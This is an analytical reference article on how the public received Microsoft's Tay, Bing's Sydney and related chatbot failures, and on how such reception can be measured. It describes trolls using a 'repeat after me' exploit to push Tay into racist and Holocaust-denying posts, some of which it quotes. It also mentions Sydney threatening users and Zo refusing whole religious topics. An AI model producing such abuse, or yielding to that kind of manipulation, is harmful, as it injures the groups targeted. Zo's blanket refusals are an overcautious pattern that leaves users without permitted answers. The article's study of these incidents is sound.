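# Public reception of quickly contained chatbot failures, from Tay to Bing's Sydney and after

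## What counts as a quickly contained chatbot failure and how its reception can be measured

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Since 2016, several chatbots have misbehaved in front of large audiences, and their operators have stopped them within hours or days. Did people see these episodes as amusing glitches because they were fixed quickly, or does something else better explain the mild reception? Did any of the episodes leave lasting worry about artificial intelligence (AI)?

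Most of the discussion concerns two Microsoft chatbots, Tay and Sydney. Microsoft released Tay, which imitated the speech of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay began to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took the account offline less than 24 hours after its release. In February 2023 the chat feature of Microsoft's search engine Bing, whose internal code name was Sydney, produced threats against some users and declarations of love to another. Microsoft capped the length of conversations within days, and the behaviour largely stopped.

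Tay and Bing's chat feature failed in different ways. Tay was the type of bot that keeps learning while it is online. Users' messages become material for its later replies, so strangers can end up reading what one group taught it. Bing's chat feature ran on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. The developer shapes such a model mostly before release, through that training and a further round that rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer. The operator then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user types anything and may set its name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. The model does not change during a conversation, but each reply depends on everything said so far, so a long or hostile exchange can push that conversation off course without affecting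 anyone else's. The distinction between the two types is not sharp, since operators can use stored conversations to train the next version of a model.

### Containment and its clock

Containment is anything the operator does to stop the behaviour. Withdrawal takes the bot offline, as with Tay. Restriction leaves it running but limits its use, for instance by capping conversation length or blocking a topic. Correction changes the model or its instructions. A correction made within hours is usually a change to instructions or filters, because retraining takes time and a rewritten system prompt can reach every user at once.

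Containment time runs from the first widely reported misbehaviour to the measure that largely ended it. It starts with public reports because readers cannot react to a fault that only testers have seen. This choice can make operators look faster than they were. If testers complained about a fault for months and the company acted two days after the first newspaper story, the containment time is two days. The end point is also uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the questions of when an AI incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Tay came back online by accident a week after its withdrawal, so its containment time is either less than a day or about a week.

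Whether such an episode counts as an incident depends on the definition used. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or communities, and calls events with only the potential for harm "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public archive of news reports about AI failures, also accepts "near harm" and lists Tay as Incident 6. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act, which imposes a legal duty to report a "serious incident", defines the term mainly by realised harm. A chatbot that insulted its users for an afternoon but injured nobody would therefore qualify for the database but might well not meet the Act's definition.

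### Attention, concern and consequence

Attention is how much people cover, search for and discuss an episode, whatever they conclude from it. Lasting concern is worry about AI that can be traced to the episode and is still visible in polls, law, company practice or public argument at least six months later. Consequence is what institutions do, such as introducing a bill, imposing a fine or adopting a new procedure for testing products before release. A bot can get a week of front-page coverage without changing anyone's mind, and a company can rewrite its testing rules after an episode that most people took for a joke. A consequence is good evidence of concern only if the people responsible for it connect it with the episode.

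Counts of news stories measure attention. They show how much coverage there was and how long it lasted, but not its tone or what readers made of it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) used these counts to study epidemics. It counted the *New York Times* stories that named a disease in the headline or lead paragraph in each quarter from 1995 to 2020, and separately counted entries in the Congressional Record, which contains statements made on the floor of the US Congress. The two counts are worth keeping separate in studies of chatbot failures too, because journalists and legislators may be interested in different things.

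*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, advises against measuring reception by counting the reports filed under each incident. Incidents had between 1 and 58 reports, but a single prolific contributor had often supplied many of them. One such contributor told the researchers that the search for more articles ended when new ones stopped being interesting or time ran out.

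Totals across years have a different flaw. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that a raw count of incidents depends on at least three things: how readily people notice and report failures, how widely people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per use. The count is roughly the product of all three, so twice as many chatbot failures in the news may mean only that twice as many people were using chatbots.

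Search interest usually comes from Google Trends, a free tool that charts how often people search for a term. The number on the chart is an index. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. The highest point on the graph serves as the 100, according to the Google News Initiative, the company's programme for journalists. If n of the N searches in a given week concern the term, the chart shows

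100 × (n/N) ÷ (the largest value of n/N in the period).

Google Trends sets the peak of each chart to 100, so bots with very different search volumes can produce the same curve. If 40 searches in every million concern a bot in its worst week and 2 in every million half a year later, the chart shows 100 and then 5. It shows the same for a bot with 4,000 and then 200 searches per million. Two separate charts therefore cannot show whether Sydney drew more searches than Tay. One chart with both terms can, but the smaller term may be hard to see, because Google displays low volumes as 0 and adds random noise that is most noticeable where interest is low. This makes the index less reliable six months after a failure, when searches are few and any lasting concern would have to appear. Names are also ambiguous, since most people who search for "Sydney" want the city. Google warns that Trends is no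 substitute for a poll and that a spike shows only that many people searched "for some unspecified reason".

Polls measure opinion directly, but they are useful here only if pollsters ask comparable samples an identically worded question before and after an episode. Even then, the results can show when opinion changed but don't establish why. Within about six weeks of the Sydney episode, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. A rise in worry about AI during 2023 could therefore have several causes, and pollsters can separate them only by asking respondents what made them worry.

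Legal and company action leaves dated documents, so it is the firmest evidence that a failure had consequences. But DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law does not prove that anyone learned from an event, since many laws do little more than add money to existing programmes. Company statements are even weaker evidence. Editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these did not meet the database's own definition, which requires a public and official acknowledgement by the developer or operator. Microsoft's blog post about Tay was one of the few that did.

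The six-month yardstick for lasting concern is this reference's own, not an established measure. It is meant to account for how alarm fades. In 1972 the political scientist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which interest in a suddenly discovered problem declines as people see what the solutions would cost. Six months should be long enough for the first burst of coverage to pass and short enough that a link to the episode can still be traced. The yardstick can miss slow effects, because policy often takes a decade or more to respond to events. It can also overstate concern, because people may retell the story of Tay ten years later without being worried by it.

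### Near misses and focusing events

In risk research, Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, describe near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, limit the term to events where there was a nontrivial expectation of disaster but, by chance, it did not occur. They deliberately exclude last-minute rescues, which people also call near misses. AI governance uses the term more widely. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define a near miss as any event that could have resulted in harm but did not. The wider sense suits chatbots better, so a near miss here is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, whether through luck or intervention. Most episodes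 involve both, since the operator switches the bot off, but it is luck if no vulnerable user has encountered it first.

The difference matters because the experiments on near-miss bias, the tendency to read a near miss as a success and so underestimate the risk, concern luck. They do not show that people make the same mistake when an engineer has intervened, and a skilled rescue may justify some confidence. Tay may also not have been a near miss at all, since its posts had already done harm. They were a near miss only relative to something worse, and there is no settled account of what that would have been.

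A focusing event is a sudden, widely known event that moves an issue up the public or political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 for a crisis or powerful symbol that pushes a neglected problem forward. In 1997 Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely, in a passage that DeLeo and colleagues quote. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it causes harm or reveals possible future harm. The actual or possible harm is concentrated in a definable area or "community of interest", and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because it is hard to know beforehand whether an event will have much focal power. Tay and Sydney were sudden and public enough to qualify. They meet the criterion of concentrated harm less clearly, although the groups that Tay abused could count as a community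 of interest.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue afterwards. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But many disasters produce no such mobilisation, and one-off events tend not to lead to new policy, which more often follows an accumulation of similar experiences. If no law followed a single chatbot failure, that was the usual outcome, and the speed of the repair isn't needed to explain it.

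### Four explanations of a mild reception

If quick containment calms people, they should be less concerned after a failure that operators stopped within hours than after one with similar content that ran for weeks. Their concern should also begin to fall when the fix arrives.

A rival explanation for why these failures cause little lasting concern is that no one was visibly hurt. If so, the speed of containment hardly matters. A bot with an identifiable victim should cause lasting concern even if its operator stopped it within an hour, and a harmless bot should be forgotten even if it ran for months.

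People may also have blamed trolls or the company that released the bot, rather than the machine. In that case press coverage should blame trolls or Microsoft, the company's reputation should suffer, and answers to general questions about AI should not change. If there was moral spillover instead, meaning that people extended a judgement about one agent's conduct to its whole group, those answers should change. Companies have an interest in shifting blame to others, and Richards and colleagues found that firms' statements to journalists and regulators often blamed the user or a third party. Trolls are a real but uncommon cause of AI failures, so an explanation that fits Tay may fit few others. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and found some malicious intent in 8, of which only 3 involved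 people manipulating an AI system into hate speech or other inappropriate content.

People may instead have seen the bots as too weak to fear, since a program that can only produce text is easy to laugh at. If so, the same misbehaviour should cause more alarm as systems gain abilities. Sydney should worry people more than Tay did, and a bot that can act on other people's computers should worry them more than either.

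These accounts are hard to separate. Fast containment helps prevent injuries, so it could affect reception that way rather than by reassuring people. The most useful cases for telling these effects apart are those in which a chatbot was stopped quickly after someone had been harmed, or slowly when no one had. Causation may also run the other way, because a loud outcry makes an operator act faster. Short containment times would then coincide with heavy attention, and a simple comparison would make speed appear to cause alarm. The effect of a chatbot's weakness is also hard to isolate, because chatbots became more capable over the same years that they gained users and news coverage, and each of these changes could have contributed to a sharper reception of later failures.

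### The episodes missing from the list

A list of quickly contained failures excludes those that were contained slowly or not at all, as well as those that no one noticed. Richards and colleagues point out that the press prefers surprising or controversial stories, and that the reports in the AI Incident Database are almost exclusively in English. As Mengesha and colleagues also stress, news-based records over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse harm. Mature high-risk industries have systems that routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

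One of the slow harms shows how large the gap between database entries and actual instances may be. With the help of a language model, Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the twelve combined many cases, and the estimated total across all twelve was between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Harm of this sort, which in several reported suicides followed thousands of private messages, does not begin with a day of public screenshots and has no obvious starting point for measuring how quickly it was contained. If the public worries more about such cases than about Tay, either the slow containment or the deaths may be the reason.

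## Microsoft's Tay in March 2016 and how it was received

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on the morning of Wednesday 23 March 2016 with the tweet "hellooooooo world!!!". People could also chat with the bot on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay wrote in slang and emoji, told jokes, gave horoscopes and commented on users' selfies. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that a handful of improvisational comedians supplied some of its repartee and that its technology came from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with many millions of users in China. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), published in *Fortune* the day after the launch.

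### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Users soon found that Tay would post whatever followed the words "repeat after me" in a message. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of their results and explained to each other how to get more. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) attributed many of the worst posts, including a call for genocide, to this function.

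Other offensive replies did not depend on it. One user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was "made up".

How the bot arrived at such answers is still unclear, because Microsoft never published how it worked. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, write that Tay added the phrases it repeated to its own vocabulary. If so, strangers could use the repeating function to teach the bot as well as to broadcast their own words. Luntz (2016), in *Microsoft's Chatbot Quickly Converted To Bigotry By The Internet*, thought Tay was mainly parroting, and argued that repeating an offensive phrase without understanding it gave no sign that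 Tay would discriminate against anyone. It is also not publicly known whether Microsoft built in the repeating function or Tay learned it.

The change also took longer than many retellings suggest. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody within minutes, but the tweets they reproduce are timestamped 8:32 pm on 23 March and 8:59 the next morning. "Hitler was right" follows at 11:45 am. These must not be US times, because by late morning on 24 March in the United States, Tay was already offline. If all three times are from the same time zone, Tay posted the last tweet more than fifteen hours after the first, in roughly its final hour online.

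The targets of Tay's abuse included Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had already endured a great deal of online harassment during Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in the games industry. Overnight she posted a screenshot in which Tay, prompted by another user, called her a whore. She blamed "content-neutral algorithms" and wrote that designers who did not ask how their product could hurt someone had failed.

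The first hint that Microsoft's staff were intervening also came from Tay's replies about Gamergate. Some users had tried to teach Tay to support the Gamergate side, and at one point it seemed to agree. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with a couple of almost identical replies, such as "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post took the repeated wording as a sign that the team behind Tay had begun to correct it. Some users objected to the containment itself, protesting the alleged editing under the hashtag #JusticeForTay and, after the bot went offline, using #FreeTay. It is hard to know how many of them were serious.

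Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* found many of them still up after Tay had gone offline, and screenshots preserved others. Microsoft withdrew the bot in the same joking voice it had used at launch. Tay's farewell, sent about sixteen hours after its first message and reproduced in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), was "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". People who wrote to Tay privately got an automatic reply about "upgrades" at the lab, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft pulls its AI chatbot*.

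Tay was already offline when American newspapers reported the story on the morning of 24 March. The Washington Post first published its article at 10:08 am. Most newspaper readers therefore learned of the misbehaviour and the withdrawal at about the same time, and only people on Twitter had watched the bot while it was running. This limits what we can learn from Tay about the effect of a quick fix, because we can't compare most readers' reactions before and after it.

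On 30 March Microsoft briefly put Tay back online by accident during testing. The bot posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Each message mentioned Tay's own username, so the loop filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay offline again and made the account private.

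MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) gave Tay's total as more than 96,000 tweets on 24 March, whereas Neff and Nagy found about 93,000 on the account at the end of April. Deletions probably explain the difference, since removing a tweet lowers an account's total. If so, Microsoft removed at least 3,000 tweets, or about 3% of the first total, and more if the loop of 30 March had added to the count. The higher figure is the better estimate of what Tay posted in its first sixteen hours. That is 6,000 tweets an hour, or 100 a minute, far more than a small team could have read before they went out.

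### Microsoft's explanation

Over two days, the emphasis in Microsoft's account of the failure moved from a bot that was still learning to people who had attacked it. In its first statement, which Ingram quoted on the morning of 24 March, the company called Tay a machine learning project and added that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a later statement, which appears in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, published an apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction*. He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", and that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

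Lee admitted a "critical oversight" but did not explain what the vulnerability was. The Washington Post and BBC's *Tay* both pointed this out at the time. The repeating function is the obvious candidate, but it cannot explain the reply about Gervais. Lee also apologised for hurtful tweets without mentioning Quinn, Jews, black people or women, all of whom Tay had abused.

His claim that Microsoft had "implemented a lot of filtering" is hard to assess. NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* reported that developers usually block words such as "Hitler" and "genocide" and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Daring Fireball's *Microsoft Disables Teen-Mimicking Chat Bot After It Started Posting Racist Tweets* (2016) quoted a BuzzFeed report in which people at Microsoft said the bot had some filters for vulgarity. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*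 notes that Tay also had prepared answers about Eric Garner, a black man who died in 2014 after police put him in a chokehold. Microsoft had evidently foreseen problems with some racially charged subjects, but it had not prepared the bot for Holocaust denial.

Microsoft had warnings it could have used. Ingram recalled that in 2015 Gawker Media had got a Coca-Cola Twitter bot to post passages from *Mein Kampf*. Ftrain, a technology blog, pointed to the developer Anthony Garvan, who had also built a bot that turned racist. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert whom Ingram quoted, thought Microsoft could have blocked certain terms, narrowed the range of replies or had people check the posts for the first few days, even if that slowed the bot down. Human checks would have slowed Tay a great deal, because it was posting 100 tweets a minute.

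In Microsoft's apology, Lee took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", which is narrower than taking responsibility for the tweets. A commentary on Northern Public Radio called this admission unsatisfying and complained that Microsoft had at first blamed its users.

Lee's comparison with China suggested the same conclusion. He wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce there and that this "great experience" had led Microsoft to try a similar bot in a different culture. The BBC concluded that Western audiences behave differently when they can influence a chatbot, and likened their conduct to teaching a Furby, a talking toy, to swear. Neff and Nagy offer another explanation, that XiaoIce ran on Chinese networks that were less public than Twitter, which had a known culture of pranks and harassment. They attribute the bot's behaviour to the combination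 of its users, its code and the platform, the last two of which Microsoft had chosen.

### Four frames in the press

Reporters covered the same tweets from four main angles, which media researchers call frames. A frame is a choice of which parts of an event to stress, and so of how readers should judge it. Many articles used more than one frame.

Joking was the first response to Tay and the one that lasted longest. NPR wrote in a headline on 24 March that "our robot overlords" were not ready yet. The same day a Twitter user, in a post that MSPoweruser reproduced, wrote that Tay had gone "full nazi" in under 24 hours and that he was "not at all concerned about the future of AI". Luntz began on 25 March by remarking that "the path to Skynet just got a little clearer", a reference to the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. On 30 March The Federalist's *The Rise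 of the Sex-Crazed Twitter Nazi Bots* (2016) recalled a researcher's prediction that AI would "help us laugh" and concluded that she had got that part right. Prospect magazine ran a comic column about Tay as late as 20 April, four weeks after the launch.

Writers who treated Tay as Microsoft's blunder responded just as quickly. On 24 March Ingram wrote that the company had apparently not set up automated filters for racist labels and common expletives, and MIT Technology Review promised to explain how Microsoft could have avoided the failure. In an essay that day on Tay as bad design, Caroline Sinders argued that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw" and the designer's responsibility. The journalist who traced the organised 4chan and 8chan campaign blamed Microsoft as well as the users, because it had put an easily abused bot on a service with a massive harassment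 problem.

Others saw Tay as evidence of a hateful internet. On this view, the chatbot itself hardly mattered and AI needed no repair. The headline of Paul Mason's *Guardian* column of 29 March stated that the hijacking "shows how the internet teems with hate". The BBC's report on the apology said Tay had confirmed that "people on the internet can be cruel". *Microsoft’s Youth-Focused Chatbot Learned Racism From the Internet*, in The Mary Sue, said Microsoft had looked into the abyss "and racism gazed back". Hugo Rifkind, in the *Spectator*, used the bot to ask where all the bile online comes from.

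Warnings about AI itself were less prominent but also appeared in the first week. In the *Telegraph* of 25 March, under a headline calling for people to teach AI machines to police themselves, Madhumita Murgia called Tay "artificial intelligence at its very worst – and it's only the beginning". Luntz, after his Skynet joke, argued at the end of his piece that Tay supported the fear of people such as Stephen Hawking that robot design is too important to leave to an unregulated private sector. O'Reilly's *Learning from Tay* granted that the episode might seem only "snigger-worthy" but described a larger problem behind it, since what people fear in AI is "our own worst selves".

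Scherer (2016) took a surprisingly light tone in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, posted on 27 March on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which exists partly to warn about AI. He introduced Tay as "by far the most entertaining AI news of the past week". But he also asked whether, if systems with more important jobs than tweeting learn bad behaviour from people, the public will still blame those people rather than the designers.

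### Whom the press held responsible

In his post for the Future of Life Institute, Scherer also wrote that the media had "overwhelmingly focused" on the people who talked to Tay rather than on its designers, although most of the stories stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble. He gave a sample of headlines but did not count them.

In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) analysed 56 news stories about Tay from 13 digital outlets. They chose the outlets for their readership or standing in Spain, and included the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and *Wired* as well as Spanish newspapers. Three coders sorted the stories into five standard frames: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. They also recorded whom each story presented as the cause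 of the failure and as its victim. The coders agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

Half the stories used responsibility as their main frame, while none used economic consequences or morality. Twitter users were held responsible in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in 17%. A third gave an orchestrated attack as the cause, 18% the interaction between people and the software, and 14% a failure in Tay's machine-learning code. A third of the stories presented Tay as the victim, sometimes as a "baby robot" that abusers had corrupted. Only 12%, about seven stories, identified the ethnic and religious groups or the women insulted in the tweets as victims. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues found no explicit discussion of hate speech and its effects on people.

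They conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events, noting that 21% of the stories repeated remarks that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made at the company's developer conference. The remark repeated most often was that Microsoft wanted technology that "gets the best of humanity and not the worst". Microsoft's message therefore reached readers, but journalists might not have blamed the company even without it, since the trolls were real and had boasted of what they did.

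The study has weaknesses as a record of the first reaction. Its stated period, April to November 2016, leaves out the week when most of the articles described above appeared. It wrongly places the launch on a Saturday and treats the accidental return of 30 March as a deliberate relaunch. The sample also reflects what people in Spain were likely to read. Still, its main result fits what Scherer noticed in the first week and supports the idea that people blamed trolls rather than AI. Neither source measured damage to Microsoft's reputation.

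### How users described the bot

Neff and Nagy studied what Twitter users thought of Tay. They gathered tweets with the hashtags #taytweets, #tayandyou and #tay from 23 March to 6 April 2016 and selected 1,000, each from a different user, that commented on the bot's actions or personality. They read the tweets for recurring themes, grouped them by wording and tone, and compared their interpretations to find blind spots. The method is meant to show how people understand an experience, not how common each view is.

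In one of two main themes, users saw Tay as a victim, a naive creature that people had spoiled. One wrote that Microsoft had no need to apologise because the bot "just held up a mirror". Others blamed millennials or compared Tay with Donald Trump. In the second theme, users saw Tay as a threat, a sign that technology was slipping out of human control. They mentioned *Frankenstein*-like monsters, Skynet and the film villain Ultron, and some suspected Microsoft of a wider plan to manipulate people.

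Neff and Nagy use the contrast to argue about agency, which they define as what users and tools do when they interact in complex systems. The first group of users attributed nearly all the agency to people, while the second attributed it to the machine. Neff and Nagy instead propose "symbiotic agency", in which users acted through Tay and Tay's output depended on what users gave it, so neither users nor Tay alone can explain the result.

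The threat theme is the more interesting of the two for understanding public concern, because it shows that the episode immediately prompted some people to talk about dangerous AI, even though the bot could only produce text. But the study doesn't show how worried people were overall, because it does not report how many of the 1,000 tweets belonged to each theme, and several of its examples read as jokes. In one, a user imagines an executive of the company behind Skynet asking what could go wrong if they opened it up to the internet. Another user calls the matter "quite scary really", which sounds sincere.

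### Tweets, searches and the missing baseline

The monitoring company Visibrain counted 133,160 tweets about the episode between Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon, not many more than the 96,000 that Tay itself had sent (*How Twitter reacted to Microsoft's racist chatbot disaster*, 2016). The most shared links led to the *Telegraph*, Business Insider, Ars Technica, The Verge and the *New York Times*. Visibrain judged that Microsoft had "reacted well" and that "most people were able to appreciate the funny side". The count is useful, but the judgement is only an impression, since Visibrain didn't break down the tweets by tone. The count also stopped before Mason's column and Tay's accidental return.

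Tay's account kept gaining followers after Microsoft withdrew the bot. MIT Technology Review reported more than 50,000 followers on 24 March, and Neff and Nagy found 189,000 at the end of April, although Tay had been offline for almost all that time. People may have followed the account out of curiosity or in the hope of another outburst.

Rivas and colleagues published a graph of worldwide searches for Tay from 21 March to 2 April 2016 to show when interest peaked. Their text gives neither daily values nor a rate of decline, so the graph does not support a figure for how fast searches fell. It also ends ten days after the launch, so it does not show how much interest remained six months later.

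These counts describe what people wrote about Tay. None was paired with polling about AI before and after the launch, so they cannot establish whether those people, or the much larger number who wrote nothing, became more or less worried about AI.

### How well "amusing glitch" describes the reaction

Plenty of the coverage supports the description, but the jokes had different targets. NPR mocked the bot as too crude to be anyone's overlord. A columnist for the Australian site Crikey mocked Microsoft, calling the tweets abhorrent but finding it funny that a few pranksters could hijack an advertisement for "one of history's richest companies". VICE News mocked humanity, suggesting that future AIs would be right to resent how people had treated the bot. Only the jokes about the bot itself treat the failure as proof that AI is too weak to fear.

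The amusement also seems to have begun before the containment. Visibrain described the online community as entertained while trolls were still feeding the bot, and the people who shared their results on 4chan plainly enjoyed themselves. A quick shutdown may have helped people stay amused, but it cannot have caused the amusement. Tay's return on 30 March is a small further test, because Microsoft briefly did not have the bot under control. The *Guardian* called it a "drug-smoking Twitter meltdown" in a headline preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*. That is hardly an alarmed tone, but the second outburst was mostly spam, which makes it a weaker test than another round of Holocaust denial would have been.

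A smaller group of writers treated the racist abuse as a real harm. Quinn and Sinders did so on the first day, and both pointed to how people could use the product to hurt others. O'Reilly compared Tay to a June 2015 error in which Google Photos labelled a black couple as "gorillas". No trolls had taught Google's software to do that, so the comparison shifted attention from the pranksters to what machines learn from the data people give them. The AI Incident Database lists Twitter users as the harmed party, and one of its classifications records an intangible harm from the racist and misogynist content.

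These judgements make it hard to attribute the mild reception to a lack of victims. Tay had a named victim within a day, and Ingram and the Washington Post both reported what had happened to her. But it caused no injury that courts or regulators would readily act on. Scherer doubted that Quinn or Gervais would sue for defamation over the tweets of "a pseudo-adolescent chatbot", and thought the question of blame probably did not matter much in law.

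## What Tay changed, and the chatbots withdrawn between 2016 and 2022

Microsoft executives continued to discuss Tay after most of the jokes about it had stopped. In September 2017, Satya Nadella said the bot had greatly influenced Microsoft's approach to AI and had taught the company to take accountability. In July 2019, Diana Kelley, a cybersecurity executive at Microsoft, said learning from Tay was an important part of expanding the team's knowledge. Executives have an interest in presenting an embarrassment as a lesson, so these remarks alone are weak evidence that Tay changed the company's approach. The design of Microsoft's next English-language chatbot is better evidence.

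### Zo and its filters

Microsoft released that bot, Zo, in December 2016, less than nine months after Tay. It started on the messaging app Kik and later spread to Facebook Messenger, GroupMe and other services. Zo mostly talked to people in private chats, so trolls had a much smaller audience than they'd had with Tay. It also refused to discuss whole subjects. In *Quartz* in July 2018, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin called Zo "politically correct to the worst possible extreme" and reported that it shut down any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether positive, negative or neutral, but would talk about Christianity.

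The filters didn't catch everything either. In July 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter, in a conversation about healthcare, that the Qur'an was very violent. Later that month it told Business Insider that Windows was spyware. Microsoft kept Zo running after both lapses and closed it in stages between March and September 2019. The insult to a religion still caused little lasting stir, though Zo had made it to one reporter and not to all of Twitter.

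### The case against learning in public

Tay also gave computer ethicists an example of a problem they had already described. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had written in 2008 that ignorance of an agent's future behaviour was itself an ethical lapse, and in 2011 that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), they argue that developers owe the public an extra "burden of care" when releasing learning software, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. The code of ordinary software is fixed at release, so somebody usually understands it well enough to trace an error to its source. Learning software keeps changing, often inside a neural network that its developers can't easily interpret, so they cannot know how it will behave and should plan for surprises. On this view, all learning software has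 the "vulnerability" that Peter Lee mentioned in Microsoft's apology.

Miller and colleagues give Microsoft little credit for the quick shutdown. They call taking Tay offline "reactive, not proactive", and it is unclear whether staff noticed the offensive tweets themselves or gave in to complaints. They think Microsoft should at least have had people monitor Tay for the first 24 hours. They claim this would have kept all the offensive behaviour from the public and left the attackers unsure whether they had succeeded. That would have required people to approve each tweet before it went out, which would have slowed the bot drastically.

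The paper ends with four demands. Developers should control the environment in which a bot first learns, be open about what they do not know, and test and filter more than they would for other software. Lawmakers should regulate better, including through something like the review boards universities use for experiments on people. Some of this would have been hard to apply to Tay. Microsoft said it had already run user studies and stress tests, and volunteers in a controlled trial might never have behaved like the users of 4chan. The argument also applies best to bots that learn while online. Several of the later failures came from systems that did not change as people used them but still surprised their developers.

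### Opinion and law

No pollster is known to have measured opinion of AI just before and after Tay, and no statute or court ruling is known to have come from it. The best contemporary evidence is a remark by Miller and colleagues, published 19 months after the launch, that in the United States there was little law, and little public pressure, to make companies adopt the protections that university researchers follow when they experiment on people. They were giving an impression and had not measured public opinion, but they would have welcomed such pressure and had reason to look for it. Tay left lasting concern among specialists, but there is no good evidence that it did so among the public.

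### How people retell Tay ten years later

People still remember Tay mainly as a lesson for engineers. In May 2026 the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) wrote that Tay had permanently changed how companies develop conversational AI. It linked the episode to today's filters, selected training data and red teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release. The article named no company or document that made this connection, and it also advertised the magazine's own course in AI for business. Ahead of Tay's anniversary, the Sardinian newspaper L'Unione Sarda, in *IA*, cited the bot as proof that machine learning absorbs the prejudices of the people it learns from. Tay also appears in teaching material, such as the *AI Trust SPANISH Case Study* (2025) from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas.

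The retellings contain errors. Exame wrote that Microsoft switched Tay off permanently after 16 hours, and in July 2026 it reran the text as *A Microsoft criou uma IA em 2016* (2026), with a headline containing the word "forever". But Tay was accidentally back on Twitter on 30 March. Exame also put the shutdown at 10 pm on launch day, whereas Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016) put it early the next morning, a difference that may be due to time zones. Exame's figure of "more than 50" offensive messages is probably far too low, given how many tweets Microsoft seems to have deleted. L'Unione Sarda, which included the accidental return, wrote that Microsoft eventually deleted the tweets, but most of them were still there at the end of April.

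The most important error in coverage of Tay concerns its safeguards. Exame described a bot with no safety barriers in its code, and L'Unione Sarda wrote that Microsoft had exposed it "without filters". But Tay had some prepared answers, and Microsoft said in its apology, preserved in the AI Incident Database, that it had prepared for many types of abuse. The error matters because it makes the problem look solved now that chatbots have filters. If Tay failed despite having filters, adding them may not be enough.

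Laptop Mag's undated article *Think Grok is bad?* used Tay to reassure readers about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The article, which also mentioned Tay's return, concluded that nobody had to worry about Grok going the same way, because Tay had learned directly from Twitter users while system prompts constrained Grok.

### Two bots removed in China

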